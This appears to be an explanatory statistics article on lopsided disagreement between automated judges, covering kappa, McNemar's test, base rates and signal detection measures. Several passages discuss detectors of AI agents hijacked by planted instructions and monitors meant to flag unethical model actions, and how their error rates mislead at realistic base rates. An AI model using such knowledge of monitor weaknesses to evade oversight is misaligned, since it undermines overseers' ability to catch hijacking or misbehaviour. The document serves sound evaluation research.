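# One-sided disagreement between automated judges: leniency, differing definitions and unequal error

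## What one-sided disagreement is and how to measure it

Two judges that label the same items yes or no usually disagree about some of them. Their disagreement is one-sided when one judge says yes to most of the disputed items. For instance, judge A may pass many answers that judge B fails, while B passes almost none that A fails. A judge may be a person, a trained classifier, a list of search patterns or a large language model (LLM) that grades according to written instructions. LLM judges now dominate the evaluation of language models, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). A model's published score therefore depends partly on the judge that produced it, and a one-sided disagreement between two judges can look like a difference between two models.

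Disagreement between judges can be almost entirely one-sided. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used automated judges to check whether a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint planted in the question. For one kind of hint, only the first judge's verdict was yes in 883 cases, and only the second's was yes in 2. These counts rule out the possibility that the judges applied the same standard and made random errors equally often in each direction, but they don't show which judge was right.

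### The two-by-two table

All the measures below start from the same four counts.

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: yes** | a | b | a + b |
| **Judge A: no** | c | d | c + d |
| **Total** | a + c | b + d | N |

The judges agree on the a items that both mark yes and the d items that both mark no. They disagree on the b items that only A marks yes and the c items that only B marks yes. Judge A's yes rate is (a + b)/N and judge B's is (a + c)/N. The a items count towards both rates, so A's rate minus B's is (b − c)/N.

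To define a few more terms, suppose two inspectors at a packing shed check 1,000 apples and mark each one damaged (yes) or not damaged (no).

- The *construct* is the property behind the verdict, as the judge's rubric, code or own reading of the task defines it. An inspector who counts only bruises and an inspector who also counts insect marks are using one word for two constructs.
- The *threshold* is the amount of evidence a judge requires before it says yes. Both inspectors may be looking for bruises, but one marks any brown spot and the other waits for a spot the size of a coin.
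- The *reference label* is the label that counts as correct when someone scores a judge. The shed might cut every apple open and record what the knife shows. A cut can miss a bruise, so a reference label can be wrong.
- The *base rate* is the share of items that are truly positive. If 100 of the 1,000 apples are damaged, it is 10%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of true positives that the judge marks yes, and *specificity* is the share of true negatives that it marks no. An inspector who marks 90 of the 100 damaged apples and leaves 855 of the 900 sound ones alone has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

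Sensitivity and specificity also describe an LLM judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines them for a judge whose yes means "this response is correct". In the paper's extreme case, a judge that passes everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it reports 100% accuracy for any system, good or bad.

Lee and colleagues take human assessment as the truth and assume that the human raters either agree or have an agreed way to resolve their differences. That is a strong assumption for subjective work. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines human ratings of software artefacts, where researchers commonly pool several ratings into a median and treat the median as correct. On one benchmark, six people rated from 0 to 4 how well commit messages (the short notes that accompany code changes)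 described a change and the reason for it. For nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. The paper uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating such a pooled label as uniquely correct. This matters for one-sided disagreement because a judge can differ from the pooled label in a consistent direction and still agree with several of the human raters.

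### What "lenient" refers to

Leniency is a low threshold for a *favourable* verdict, relative to another judge or to a reference; its opposite is severity. Whether a lenient judge says yes more or less often depends on what yes stands for. In *AdversaBench* (2026), a system that searches for prompts on which language models fail, a judge's leniency is its share of pass verdicts, and a more lenient judge misses more failures. When yes means that a safety judge has found a violation, a lenient judge says yes less often. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use the word in this second way in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where they expect a judge that moves from a strict policy to a lenient one to change verdicts from unsafe to safe.

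A safety judge that flags few items and a grader that passes many are both lenient, although the judge has a low yes rate and the grader a high one. In the apple example, the lenient inspector has the lower yes rate when yes means "damaged". If the shed recodes the same marks so that yes means "fit for sale", the same inspector has the higher yes rate, and b and c swap. Anyone who reports that judge A is "more positive" than judge B has to say what a positive verdict means, or readers cannot tell which judge is more lenient.

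The *AdversaBench* usage has a second ambiguity. A judge's share of pass verdicts depends on the quality of the work as well as on the judge, since any competent judge passes more of a good batch than of a bad one. Two judges' pass shares are comparable when both have marked the same items, as in the two-by-two table.

### Why agreement figures hide direction

The usual summary of two judges is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict, (a + d)/N. It reflects the total number of disputed items, b + c, but not how they divide between b and c. For example, two pairs of judges might each rate 1,000 items, with 600 joint yes verdicts and 200 joint no verdicts. If b and c are both 100 in the first pair, while b is 200 and c is 0 in the second, raw agreement is 80% in both.

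Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for chance agreement, does no better. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two judges with these yes rates would reach if they gave their verdicts independently of each other. In the first pair both yes rates are 70%, so pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and kappa is 0.22/0.42, or 0.52. In the second pair the yes rates are 80% and 60%, so pₑ = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 and kappa is 0.24/0.44, or 0.55. The wholly one-sided disagreement gets the *better* score.

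A little algebra explains the result. Let m be the average of the two yes rates and δ the difference between them. Then

pₑ = m² + (1 − m)² − δ²/2

Moving disputed items from one cell to the other widens δ without changing m or observed agreement, so chance agreement falls and kappa rises. Kappa measures how well the judges agree within the limit set by the gap between their yes rates. Because δ is squared, swapping the two judges doesn't change kappa, so kappa can't show which of them says yes more often.

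Statisticians have known for decades that kappa can rise when disagreement becomes more one-sided. Two tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) each have 40 joint yes and 20 joint no verdicts out of 100. Kappa is 0.17 when the disputed items split 20 to 20 and 0.24 when they split 35 to 5, which Shankar and Bangdiwala call "contrary to what is desired". Switching to another coefficient does not obviously help. On the same tables, the B-statistic, which they recommend in place of kappa, also rises, from 0.38 to 0.42, while AC1 stays at 0.23. They also describe a simple remedy. Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993 that a signed "bias index" be printed beside kappa. The index is (b − c)/N, the difference in yes rates.

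Kappa has a separate and better-known weakness when nearly all the labels are the same. Chance agreement is then so high that observed agreement can barely exceed it. One *AdversaBench* judge passed one item and another passed three. They agreed on 87% of items, yet kappa was −0.053. Because near-universal "no" labels are common in safety work, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. Reporting both is sensible, but neither figure shows the direction of the disagreement.

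Current advice on LLM judges is mostly about which of these two figures to use. Norman and colleagues ran 21 LLM judges through about 541,000 judgements and found that raw agreement overstates how well all of them perform. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. They recommend kappa, or a close relative of it, as the headline number in any validation. Their protocol includes one test for lopsidedness, which checks whether a judge favours the answer it reads first, but it doesn't check which way a judge's disagreements with the human labels lean. The benchmarks they used mostly involve choosing the better of two answers, a task in which leniency has no obvious meaning. But many judges in practice give a pass or a fail, and a wholly one-sided judge of that kind would get through validation with a slightly higher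 kappa.

The one-sided pair in the two invented tables also shows that sensitivity and specificity depend on which judge is the reference. If judge B's verdicts are the reference labels, judge A has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 50%, because A marks as yes 200 of the 400 items that B marks as no. If A's verdicts are the reference, B has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 100%. Both calculations use the same four counts, but each treats every disagreement as an error by the judge that is not the reference.

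### McNemar's test

The standard test for a lopsided split dates from 1947 and bears the name of the psychologist Quinn McNemar. Its null hypothesis is that the two judges have equal yes rates in the population the items come from. Since the joint yes items cancel, this is the same as the hypothesis that a disputed item is as likely to fall in b as in c. Under that hypothesis each disputed item is a fair coin toss. The count b then has mean (b + c)/2 and variance (b + c)/4, and squaring its distance from the mean and dividing by the variance gives

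χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

which, with enough disputed items, follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Values above 3.84 correspond to p < 0.05. For the invented pairs the statistic is 0 when the split is 100 to 100, and 200 when it is 200 to 0, so the test separates two tables that kappa could hardly tell apart. With fewer than about 25 disputed items the usual advice is to compute the coin-toss probability directly. A split of 9 to 1 gives a two-sided p of 0.02. With five disputed items or fewer, even a clean sweep by one judge cannot get below 0.05.

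A small p-value is evidence that the yes rates differ, but it is a poor guide to how much they differ, because the statistic grows with the number of items. For hints that Young labels "grader" hints, one judge alone returned yes in 313 cases and the other alone in 230. The statistic is 12.7 and p is below 0.001, but the yes rates, 80.6% and 77.7%, are 2.9 percentage points apart. If the same judges had rated a tenth as many items with the same proportions (31 against 23), the statistic would be about 1.2 and p about 0.28.

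The p-value doesn't identify the cause either. It depends only on b and c, and a looser threshold, a broader definition or a higher rate of plain mistakes can all produce the same values. A large p-value also doesn't mean that the judges are interchangeable. If two judges each say yes to 500 of 1,000 items, but never to the same one, they disagree on every item and the test statistic is still zero.

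The test assumes that the disputed items are independent of one another, which is often untrue of evaluation data. In Young's study, twelve models answered the same 498 questions, so a single awkwardly worded question could produce several disputed cases that all lean the same way. This could hardly explain a split of 883 to 2, but it could well weaken the evidence from a split of 313 to 230. A common remedy is to resample whole groups of related verdicts, rather than single ones, when estimating the uncertainty. Weng and colleagues ran each judge several times on each item and resampled by item.

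### How much of the disagreement is one-sided

A measure of size has to sit beside the test. Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, supply a simple one, from a field that compares maps made from satellite images. Two maps of a region can differ because one shows more forest than the other, or because they show equal amounts of forest in different places. Pontius and Millones call the first part quantity disagreement and the second part allocation disagreement, and they recommend reporting the two instead of kappa, which they judged "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the practical applications in remote sensing they had seen. For two judges and a yes-or-no label the parts are

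quantity disagreement = |b − c| / N

allocation disagreement = 2 · min(b, c) / N

and they add up to the total, (b + c)/N. The second formula has a concrete reading. Match each item that only A marks yes with an item that only B marks yes. Every such pair cancels out of the yes rates, and the number of pairs is the smaller of b and c. What remains after the matching is the one-sided surplus.

The table below sets the invented pairs beside two rows of Young's data, chosen because raw agreement is close to 80% in all four.

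| | b | c | Raw agreement | Kappa | McNemar χ² | Quantity | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, even split | 100 | 100 | 80.0% | 0.52 | 0 | 0% | 20.0% |
| Invented, one-sided | 200 | 0 | 80.0% | 0.55 | 200 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Young, "grader" hints | 313 | 230 | 80.8% | 0.42 | 12.7 | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Young, "unethical" hints | 432 | 141 | 82.3% | 0.35 | 147.8 | 9.0% | 8.7% |

For the grader hints, most of the disagreement runs in both directions and cancels out, despite the tiny p-value. For the unethical hints, about half of it is surplus in one direction. The agreement column alone would make the four pairs of judges look nearly equal. The kappa column would be misleading in a different way, because the most one-sided pair has the highest kappa.

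Quantity disagreement is an absolute difference, so the write-up should still name the judge with the higher yes rate or print b and c. Researchers have been slow to adopt even the simple version. In *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) reviewed 200 articles that cited the 2011 paper. Only a quarter had both dropped kappa and reported the components, and another quarter had done neither.

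The lopsidedness itself is the share b/(b + c): 50% for an even split and 100% when every disputed yes comes from judge A. It needs an interval, because the number of disputed items can be small even when N is large. The simplest textbook interval misbehaves near the ends of the scale (for 9 out of 10 it runs to 109%), so the Wilson score interval, which Young uses for the overall yes rates, is a better choice. With n = b + c, s = b/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

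[ s + z²/(2n) ± z · √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

When 9 disputed items go one way and 1 goes the other, the interval runs from 60% to 98%, so the lean could be anything from mild to near-total. The interval is 53% to 62% for the grader hints and 72% to 79% for the unethical hints. The caution about related items applies to these intervals as well as to the test. If the data are clustered, the true uncertainty is likely to be wider than the intervals show.

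A report needs both the share, which measures how lopsided the disagreements are, and the quantity component, which measures how far they shift the yes rate. A split of 9 to 1 in a set of 10,000 items is very lopsided but shifts the yes rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The standard error of the shift, (b − c)/N, is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, which for the grader hints gives an interval of about 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points. Young also gives a separate interval for each judge's overall yes rate, but only as description, and uses McNemar's test for inference because both judges marked the same cases and separate intervals ignore the pairing. There is no accepted cut-off for how lopsided a split must be to count as one-sided. Pontius and colleagues argue against such cut-offs in general, because they think a measure should fit the question and not certify a result as acceptable.

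With more than two categories, the table has k rows and k columns, and the Stuart–Maxwell test replaces McNemar's. Its null hypothesis is that each category's share of the labels is the same for both judges. Quantity disagreement becomes half the sum of the absolute differences between the judges' category shares. Direction is harder to define. If the categories have an order, such as marks from 1 to 5, one can make a two-by-two table for each mark above the lowest, recording whether each judge gave that mark or higher. These tables also show whether one judge is more generous throughout the scale or only near the top. Unordered categories have no single direction, so one can only compare which labels each judge uses more.

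A large b and a small c have three possible explanations. The judges may measure the same property but apply different thresholds, so that one returns yes on weaker evidence. They may measure different properties, with one definition including cases that the other excludes. Or they may share a definition but make errors at different rates. When the base rate is skewed, even modest differences in accuracy can make almost all the disagreements go in one direction.

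## How unequal accuracy and base rates make disagreement lopsided

Unequal accuracy can make disagreement lopsided even when neither judge favours yes over no. Suppose the two apple inspectors receive a crate with no damaged apples. The only possible mistake is to mark a sound apple as damaged, so the more careless inspector marks more apples and looks stricter. If every apple in the crate is damaged, the only possible mistake is to miss one, so the same inspector looks more lenient.

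### From error rates to disputed items

Let π be the base rate, and write Se and Sp for a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Judge A says yes to a share Se(A) of the true positives and, mistakenly, to a share 1 − Sp(A) of the true negatives. Its yes rate is therefore

π · Se(A) + (1 − π) · [1 − Sp(A)]

Subtracting the same expression for judge B gives the difference in yes rates:

π · [Se(A) − Se(B)] + (1 − π) · [Sp(B) − Sp(A)]

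The first term comes from the true positives and the second from the true negatives. If B is the more accurate judge on both kinds of item, the first term is negative and the second is positive, so the sign of the total depends on the base rate. The terms cancel when

π = [Sp(B) − Sp(A)] / ( [Sp(B) − Sp(A)] + [Se(B) − Se(A)] )

The less accurate judge returns yes more often below this base rate, and the more accurate judge does above it. If A instead has higher sensitivity and lower specificity, both terms are positive and A returns yes more often at every base rate.

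The difference in yes rates fixes b − c but not b and c themselves, which also depend on how often the judges are wrong about the same items. The simplest assumption, which Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, also makes, is that the judges err independently given the truth. Among items with the same true label, a mistake by one judge then makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. An item falls in b if it is a true positive that A catches and B misses, or a true negative that A flags and B leaves alone:

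b = N · ( π · Se(A) · [1 − Se(B)] + (1 − π) · [1 − Sp(A)] · Sp(B) )

c = N · ( π · Se(B) · [1 − Se(A)] + (1 − π) · [1 − Sp(B)] · Sp(A) )

Suppose two judges with no lean label 10,000 items. Judge A errs on 10% of the true positives and 10% of the true negatives, and judge B errs on 2% of each. At a base rate of 5%, there are 500 true positives and 9,500 true negatives. Judge A alone labels as positive 500 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 9 of the true positives and 9,500 × 0.10 × 0.98 = 931 of the true negatives, so b is 940. Judge B alone labels as positive 500 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 49 of the true positives and 9,500 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 171 of the true negatives, so c is 220.

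| Base rate | A's yes rate | B's yes rate | b | c | b/(b + c) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.0% | 6.8% | 940 | 220 | 81% | 88.4% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 580 | 580 | 50% | 88.4% | 0.77 |
| 95% | 86.0% | 93.2% | 220 | 940 | 19% | 88.4% | 0.39 |

The judges disagree on 1,160 items in every row. In the first row, McNemar's statistic is 447, which looks like overwhelming evidence that A is the more lenient judge. The last row appears to give equally strong evidence for the opposite, although neither judge has changed.

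This mechanism can produce only a limited imbalance. Among true negatives alone, the ratio of b to c equals the ratio of the two judges' odds of a false yes, here about 5.4. Even with no true positives, A would therefore give at most 84% of the disputed yeses. To reach Young's split of 883 to 2 this way, with A wrong on 10% of the negatives, B could wrongly say yes to no more than about one negative in 4,000. A split that extreme probably has another cause as well, such as a real difference in threshold or definition, or a tendency for the judges to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes reduce b and c by the same number, which makes the split more lopsided.

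### Rare events and easy tasks

Much safety work looks for rare events, with base rates close to zero. Most of the difference between two judges' counts then comes from false positives, and the noisier judge seems too quick to flag. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a million messages would contain about 100 such cases. Suppose two judges both catch all 100, but one wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary messages (99.9% specificity) and the other one in 10,000 (99.99%). The first would report about 1,100 cases, more than five times as many as the second, which would report about 200. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures it reports.

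The same problem arises with agent logs. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and flag sessions in which planted instructions have taken over the agent. One detector gives a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions are hijacked, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven published evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Two detectors could therefore flag similar numbers of sessions in a balanced test and very different numbers in use.

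Testing at a realistic base rate requires knowing that rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, scores its monitors as if 8% of cases were positive. That figure is the rate of malicious requests from users, the closest available proxy for the rate at which models misbehave.

On tasks where most answers are right, the noisier judge looks harsh instead. The last row of the table could describe two graders of a model that answers 95% of questions correctly. Judge B would report 93.2% and judge A 86.0%, and a team that replaced B with A might think the model had got worse. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which five LLM judges labelled prompts as requests for code or for knowledge. In one collection the consensus label was "code" for all 160 prompts, and observed agreement averaged 85%. If the consensus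 is right, every mistake there is a wrong "knowledge" label, so the judge with the most mistakes will seem to favour "knowledge", whatever the reason for them.

### How a skewed base rate can hide a lean

The base rate can also make a biased judge look balanced. Suppose we compare judge C's verdicts on policy violations with labels known to be correct. C misses 40% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the clean items, so it is twenty times as likely to err on a violation as on a clean item. Among 10,000 items with a base rate of 5%, it misses 200 violations and wrongly flags 190 clean items. Its verdicts put the violation rate at 4.9%, close to the true 5%, and McNemar's statistic is a negligible 0.26. On a test set of the same size in which half the items are violations, C would miss 2,000 violations and wrongly flag 100 clean items.

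C looks balanced because 5% is almost exactly its crossover point, the base rate at which its two kinds of mistake cancel. Lee and colleagues give the formula for a single judge:

(1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

For C this is 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%. In their example, a judge passes 30% of the wrong answers and fails 10% of the right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

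Medical tests show the same effect. Habibzadeh (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, describes a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If 20% of 1,000 people have the disease, the test produces 40 false positives and 40 false negatives. If 30% have it, the test produces 35 false positives and 60 false negatives. Habibzadeh proposes reporting a "misdiagnosis direction index", which is false positives minus false negatives, as a share of everyone tested. This is the bias index with the correct labels as judge B. It describes the errors to expect in a given population, but it is a poor measure of the test's own tendency to err in one direction. At 20% prevalence the index is zero, even though the test is wrong four times as often for sick people as for healthy people.

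### What the base rate does to agreement figures

In the three-row table, kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.39 as the base rate moves away from 50%, while raw agreement and both judges' accuracy stay the same. Kappa again falls because chance agreement is high, rising here from 50% to 81%. Shankar and Bangdiwala trace this paradox to Feinstein and Cicchetti's 1990 work. Gwet calculated the effect for two raters who each err 10% of the time. The raters agree on 82% of items at every base rate, but their kappa is 0.64 at a base rate of 50%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%.

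The effect is just as large in real ratings. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a study where examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 as yes and one as no, and kappa was 0.18. Splitting the agreed ratings 27 to 26 instead, with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77. A low kappa on rare-event data is therefore weak evidence against either judge, and kappas from data sets with different base rates are not comparable.

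Balanced labels lower chance agreement, but recent work on LLM judges sometimes assumes the opposite. Norman and colleagues found a wider gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench than on their other benchmarks, and they attribute it to balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement. A likelier cause is that their raw-agreement figure excludes the comparisons that humans called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them.

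Statisticians have proposed several supplements to kappa. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested separate figures for agreement on yes, 2a/(2a + b + c), and agreement on no, 2d/(2d + b + c). For the invented judges at a base rate of 5%, these are 44% and 94%, so a yes from one judge is a poor guide to the other's verdict. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin suggested reporting a prevalence index, (a − d)/N, alongside the bias index. They also proposed an adjusted kappa, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is 0.77 in all three rows of the table, so it removes the effect of the base rate, but like raw agreement, it does not show the direction of disagreement.

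None of these figures can be used to tell noise from a lean, because they are all calculated from the same four counts. In the first row of the table, a is 460, b is 940, c is 220 and d is 8,380. Two even-handed judges of unequal accuracy produced those counts in the example, but the counts would be the same if A never made a mistake, the true base rate were 14%, and B missed two-thirds of the positives.

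### Comparing the judges within each true class

Reference labels can resolve the ambiguity if the judges are compared separately on items that are truly positive and items that are truly negative. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many items of each kind the data set contains. In the three-row example, A's sensitivity and specificity are each 8 percentage points below B's at every base rate, even though b − c changes from +720 to −720.

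Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a real pair of safety judges that differ in another way. On 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations, judge A flagged 196 and judge B flagged 116. A caught 16 more violations than B (63 against 47) and raised 64 more false alarms (133 against 69). A's sensitivity is 76% and B's is 57%, while A's specificity is about 85% and B's about 92%. Because A flags a larger share of both the violations and the clean responses, it would flag more than B at any base rate, unlike the noisy judge in the invented example. The totals of 196 and 116 could have come from either kind of pair.

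Collot and colleagues recommend choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. They prefer it because plain accuracy, precision (the share of yes verdicts that are correct) and the F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) all change with the base rate. Their judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, but judge B has the higher plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is a sensible basis for choosing a judge, but it doesn't show whether a judge is more prone to false positives or false negatives. Habibzadeh's test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, and so would a test with those two rates swapped. Explaining a one-sided disagreement therefore requires both rates.

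Estimating both sensitivity and specificity takes many labels when one class is rare. If people label 500 randomly chosen items at a base rate of 5%, they will find about 25 true positives. A judge that catches 20 of those has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 61% to 91%. If its estimated specificity on the other 475 items is about 95%, the interval is much narrower, from 93% to 97%. Collecting 200 true positives at random would take about 4,000 labels at a base rate of 5%, and about two million at 0.01%. Collot and colleagues point out that every way of rebalancing such a set has a drawback, since discarding negatives wastes costly labels and adding positives distorts the distribution.

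To find out only how two judges differ, it is enough to label the items they disagree on. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those items cancel out of the comparison. In the example with a 5% base rate, that means labeling 1,160 items instead of 10,000. Of the disputed items, 58 are actually positive, and B is right on 49 of them and A on 9. The other 1,102 are actually negative, and B is right on 931 and A on 171. We can then run McNemar's test on each group separately. A is right less often than B in both groups, which points to noise. If A had been right more often on the positives and less often on the negatives, that would have pointed to a lean toward positive verdicts.

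This shortcut doesn't give either judge's error rates, because shared mistakes stay unlabelled. It also needs enough true positives. At a base rate of 0.5%, the same 10,000 items would contain about six disputed positives, too few to support firm conclusions. The documentation of *Compbdt*, a program that compares two diagnostic tests on the same patients, gives a separate rule for samples of 100 or fewer with a prevalence of 10% or less, because simulations showed that prevalence and sample size affect the reliability of the usual tests.

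Error rates within a true class can also change when the items change. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the proportion of hard negatives, clean sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Their detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the agent records it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. The labelled items therefore have to resemble the ones the judges disagreed on.

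## Leniency as a difference in threshold

In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America raised the concern that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) recount in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this was puzzling until it was partly explained by different thresholds, with some radiologists calling an image positive on weaker evidence than others did. Radiologists responded by examining every image with a low threshold first, then re-examining the positive ones with a high threshold.

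Two judges with different thresholds can be equally good at telling good items from bad ones and still disagree almost entirely in one direction. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures a judge's threshold and this ability separately.

### The signal detection model

In this model, the judge's evidence about each item is a single number, and the judge says yes when that number is above its threshold. The number is higher on average for good items than for bad ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some bad items look better than some good ones. Raising the threshold makes the judge say yes to fewer bad items but also to fewer good ones, so only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once.

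In the examples below, yes means "this item is good" unless stated otherwise. The hit rate H is the judge's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate F is one minus its specificity. The standard version of the model assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation in both. Two formulas then recover the judge's ability and its threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

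c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.933) is 1.5. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average good item and the average bad item, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between those two averages. The judge leans towards yes when c is negative and towards no when it is positive.

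From here on, "criterion c" means the signal detection measure, and "cell c" means the unrelated count in the two-by-two table of items on which only judge B returns yes.

Like sensitivity and specificity, d′ and criterion c do not depend on the base rate. Of the two noisy judges in the previous section, one erred on 10% of each class and the other on 2%. Their d′ values are 2.56 and 4.11, and criterion c is zero for both. Judge C, which missed 40% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of clean items, has a criterion c of 0.90. Criterion c therefore shows Judge C's lean towards answering no even at the base rate where its two kinds of error cancelled out.

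The two real safety judges from Collot and colleagues appear to differ in threshold. The judge that flagged 196 responses has a d′ of 1.76 and a criterion c of 0.18, and the one that flagged 116 has a d′ of 1.61 and a criterion c of 0.64. With only 83 violations in the sample, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

### What pure leniency does to the two-by-two table

Suppose judges A and B each assess 500 good and 500 bad items. The evidence averages 2 for good items and 0 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. Judge A outputs yes when the evidence is above 0.5, and judge B when it is above 1.5.

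| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hit rate | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion c | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Yes rate | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 81.2% |

The judges are equally accurate, but A passes 154 bad items and fails 33 good ones, while B does the reverse.

If both judges see the same evidence, A passes every item that B passes, because any evidence above B's threshold of 1.5 is also above A's threshold of 0.5. The judges disagree only about items with evidence between 0.5 and 1.5, of which 121 are good and 121 are bad. Cell b is therefore 242 and cell c is zero.

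Judges rarely see exactly the same evidence. One may notice a flaw that the other overlooks, and an LLM judge may weigh the same answer differently from one run to the next. At the other extreme, the two judges' evidence is independent once we know whether the item is good or bad. The formulas from the previous section then give

b = 500 × 0.933 × 0.309 + 500 × 0.309 × 0.933 = 288

cell c = 500 × 0.067 × 0.691 + 500 × 0.691 × 0.067 = 46

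Between these extremes, if the judges' evidence has a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the counts are 262 and 20. Cell b exceeds cell c by 242 in all three cases because the difference depends only on the judges' yes rates. So if the judges share a construct, the surplus in the larger cell comes from their thresholds, and the size of the smaller cell reflects how far their evidence differs.

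The smaller cell also depends on how far apart the thresholds are. With thresholds of 0 and 2 and independent evidence, the counts are 489 and 11. In the first example, a count of 11 would have suggested largely shared evidence, but here the judges share none beyond the item's true class. The observed count is therefore best compared with the count that independent evidence would give, and calculating that count requires both judges' hit and false-alarm rates.

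Any two thresholds on the same evidence produce perfect nesting, whatever the shape of the distributions. Young's split of 883 to 2 is what two thresholds on nearly identical evidence would produce, but a broad definition that contains a narrow one would also produce nested verdicts.

In the worked example, A's yes rate is 24.2 percentage points above B's at every base rate, because the gap is the same among good items as among bad ones. With other thresholds, the size of the gap would vary with the base rate, but its direction would not. A noisy judge, by contrast, can appear lenient at one base rate and strict at another.

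Neither threshold is inherently a mistake. An evidence level of 0.5 is 0.37 times as likely for a good item as for a bad one. When the two groups are equally large, passing an item at that level makes sense if failing a good item is at least 2.7 times as bad as passing a bad one. Judge B's threshold is right when passing a bad item is worse by the same factor. A first screen that feeds into human review might reasonably use A's threshold, and a final safety check might use B's. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a similar result for juries, where instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

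### Where the estimates can mislead

The sign of criterion c causes confusion for two reasons. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, so their negative values mean a lean towards no. Papers also differ in which verdict they count as yes. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a rejection as yes, so a more negative c in its results means a stricter judge.

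A criterion c of zero has no fixed meaning, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the averages of the good and bad items. If a judge's threshold is 1, good items average 2 and bad items average 0, then c is zero. If someone replaces the bad items with near misses that average 1, the midpoint moves to 1.5 and c becomes −0.5. The judge now looks lenient, although it hasn't changed. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that for this reason criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable. Two judges that mark the same items share a midpoint, so the difference between their criteria is more trustworthy than either value alone, provided that their d′ is similar.

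Criterion c also reflects any preference for a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues asked language models whether it would be wise to use a given tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They then reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. A model with a high threshold for acting tends to advise against using the tool under both wordings, whereas one that prefers the word "no" tends to advise against it under the first and for it under the second. Of the 16 models tested, four had a strong preference for "no" and a threshold close to neutral, while the other twelve still tended to advise against acting after correction for word preference. The same check would work for a judge asked both whether an answer is right and whether it is wrong.

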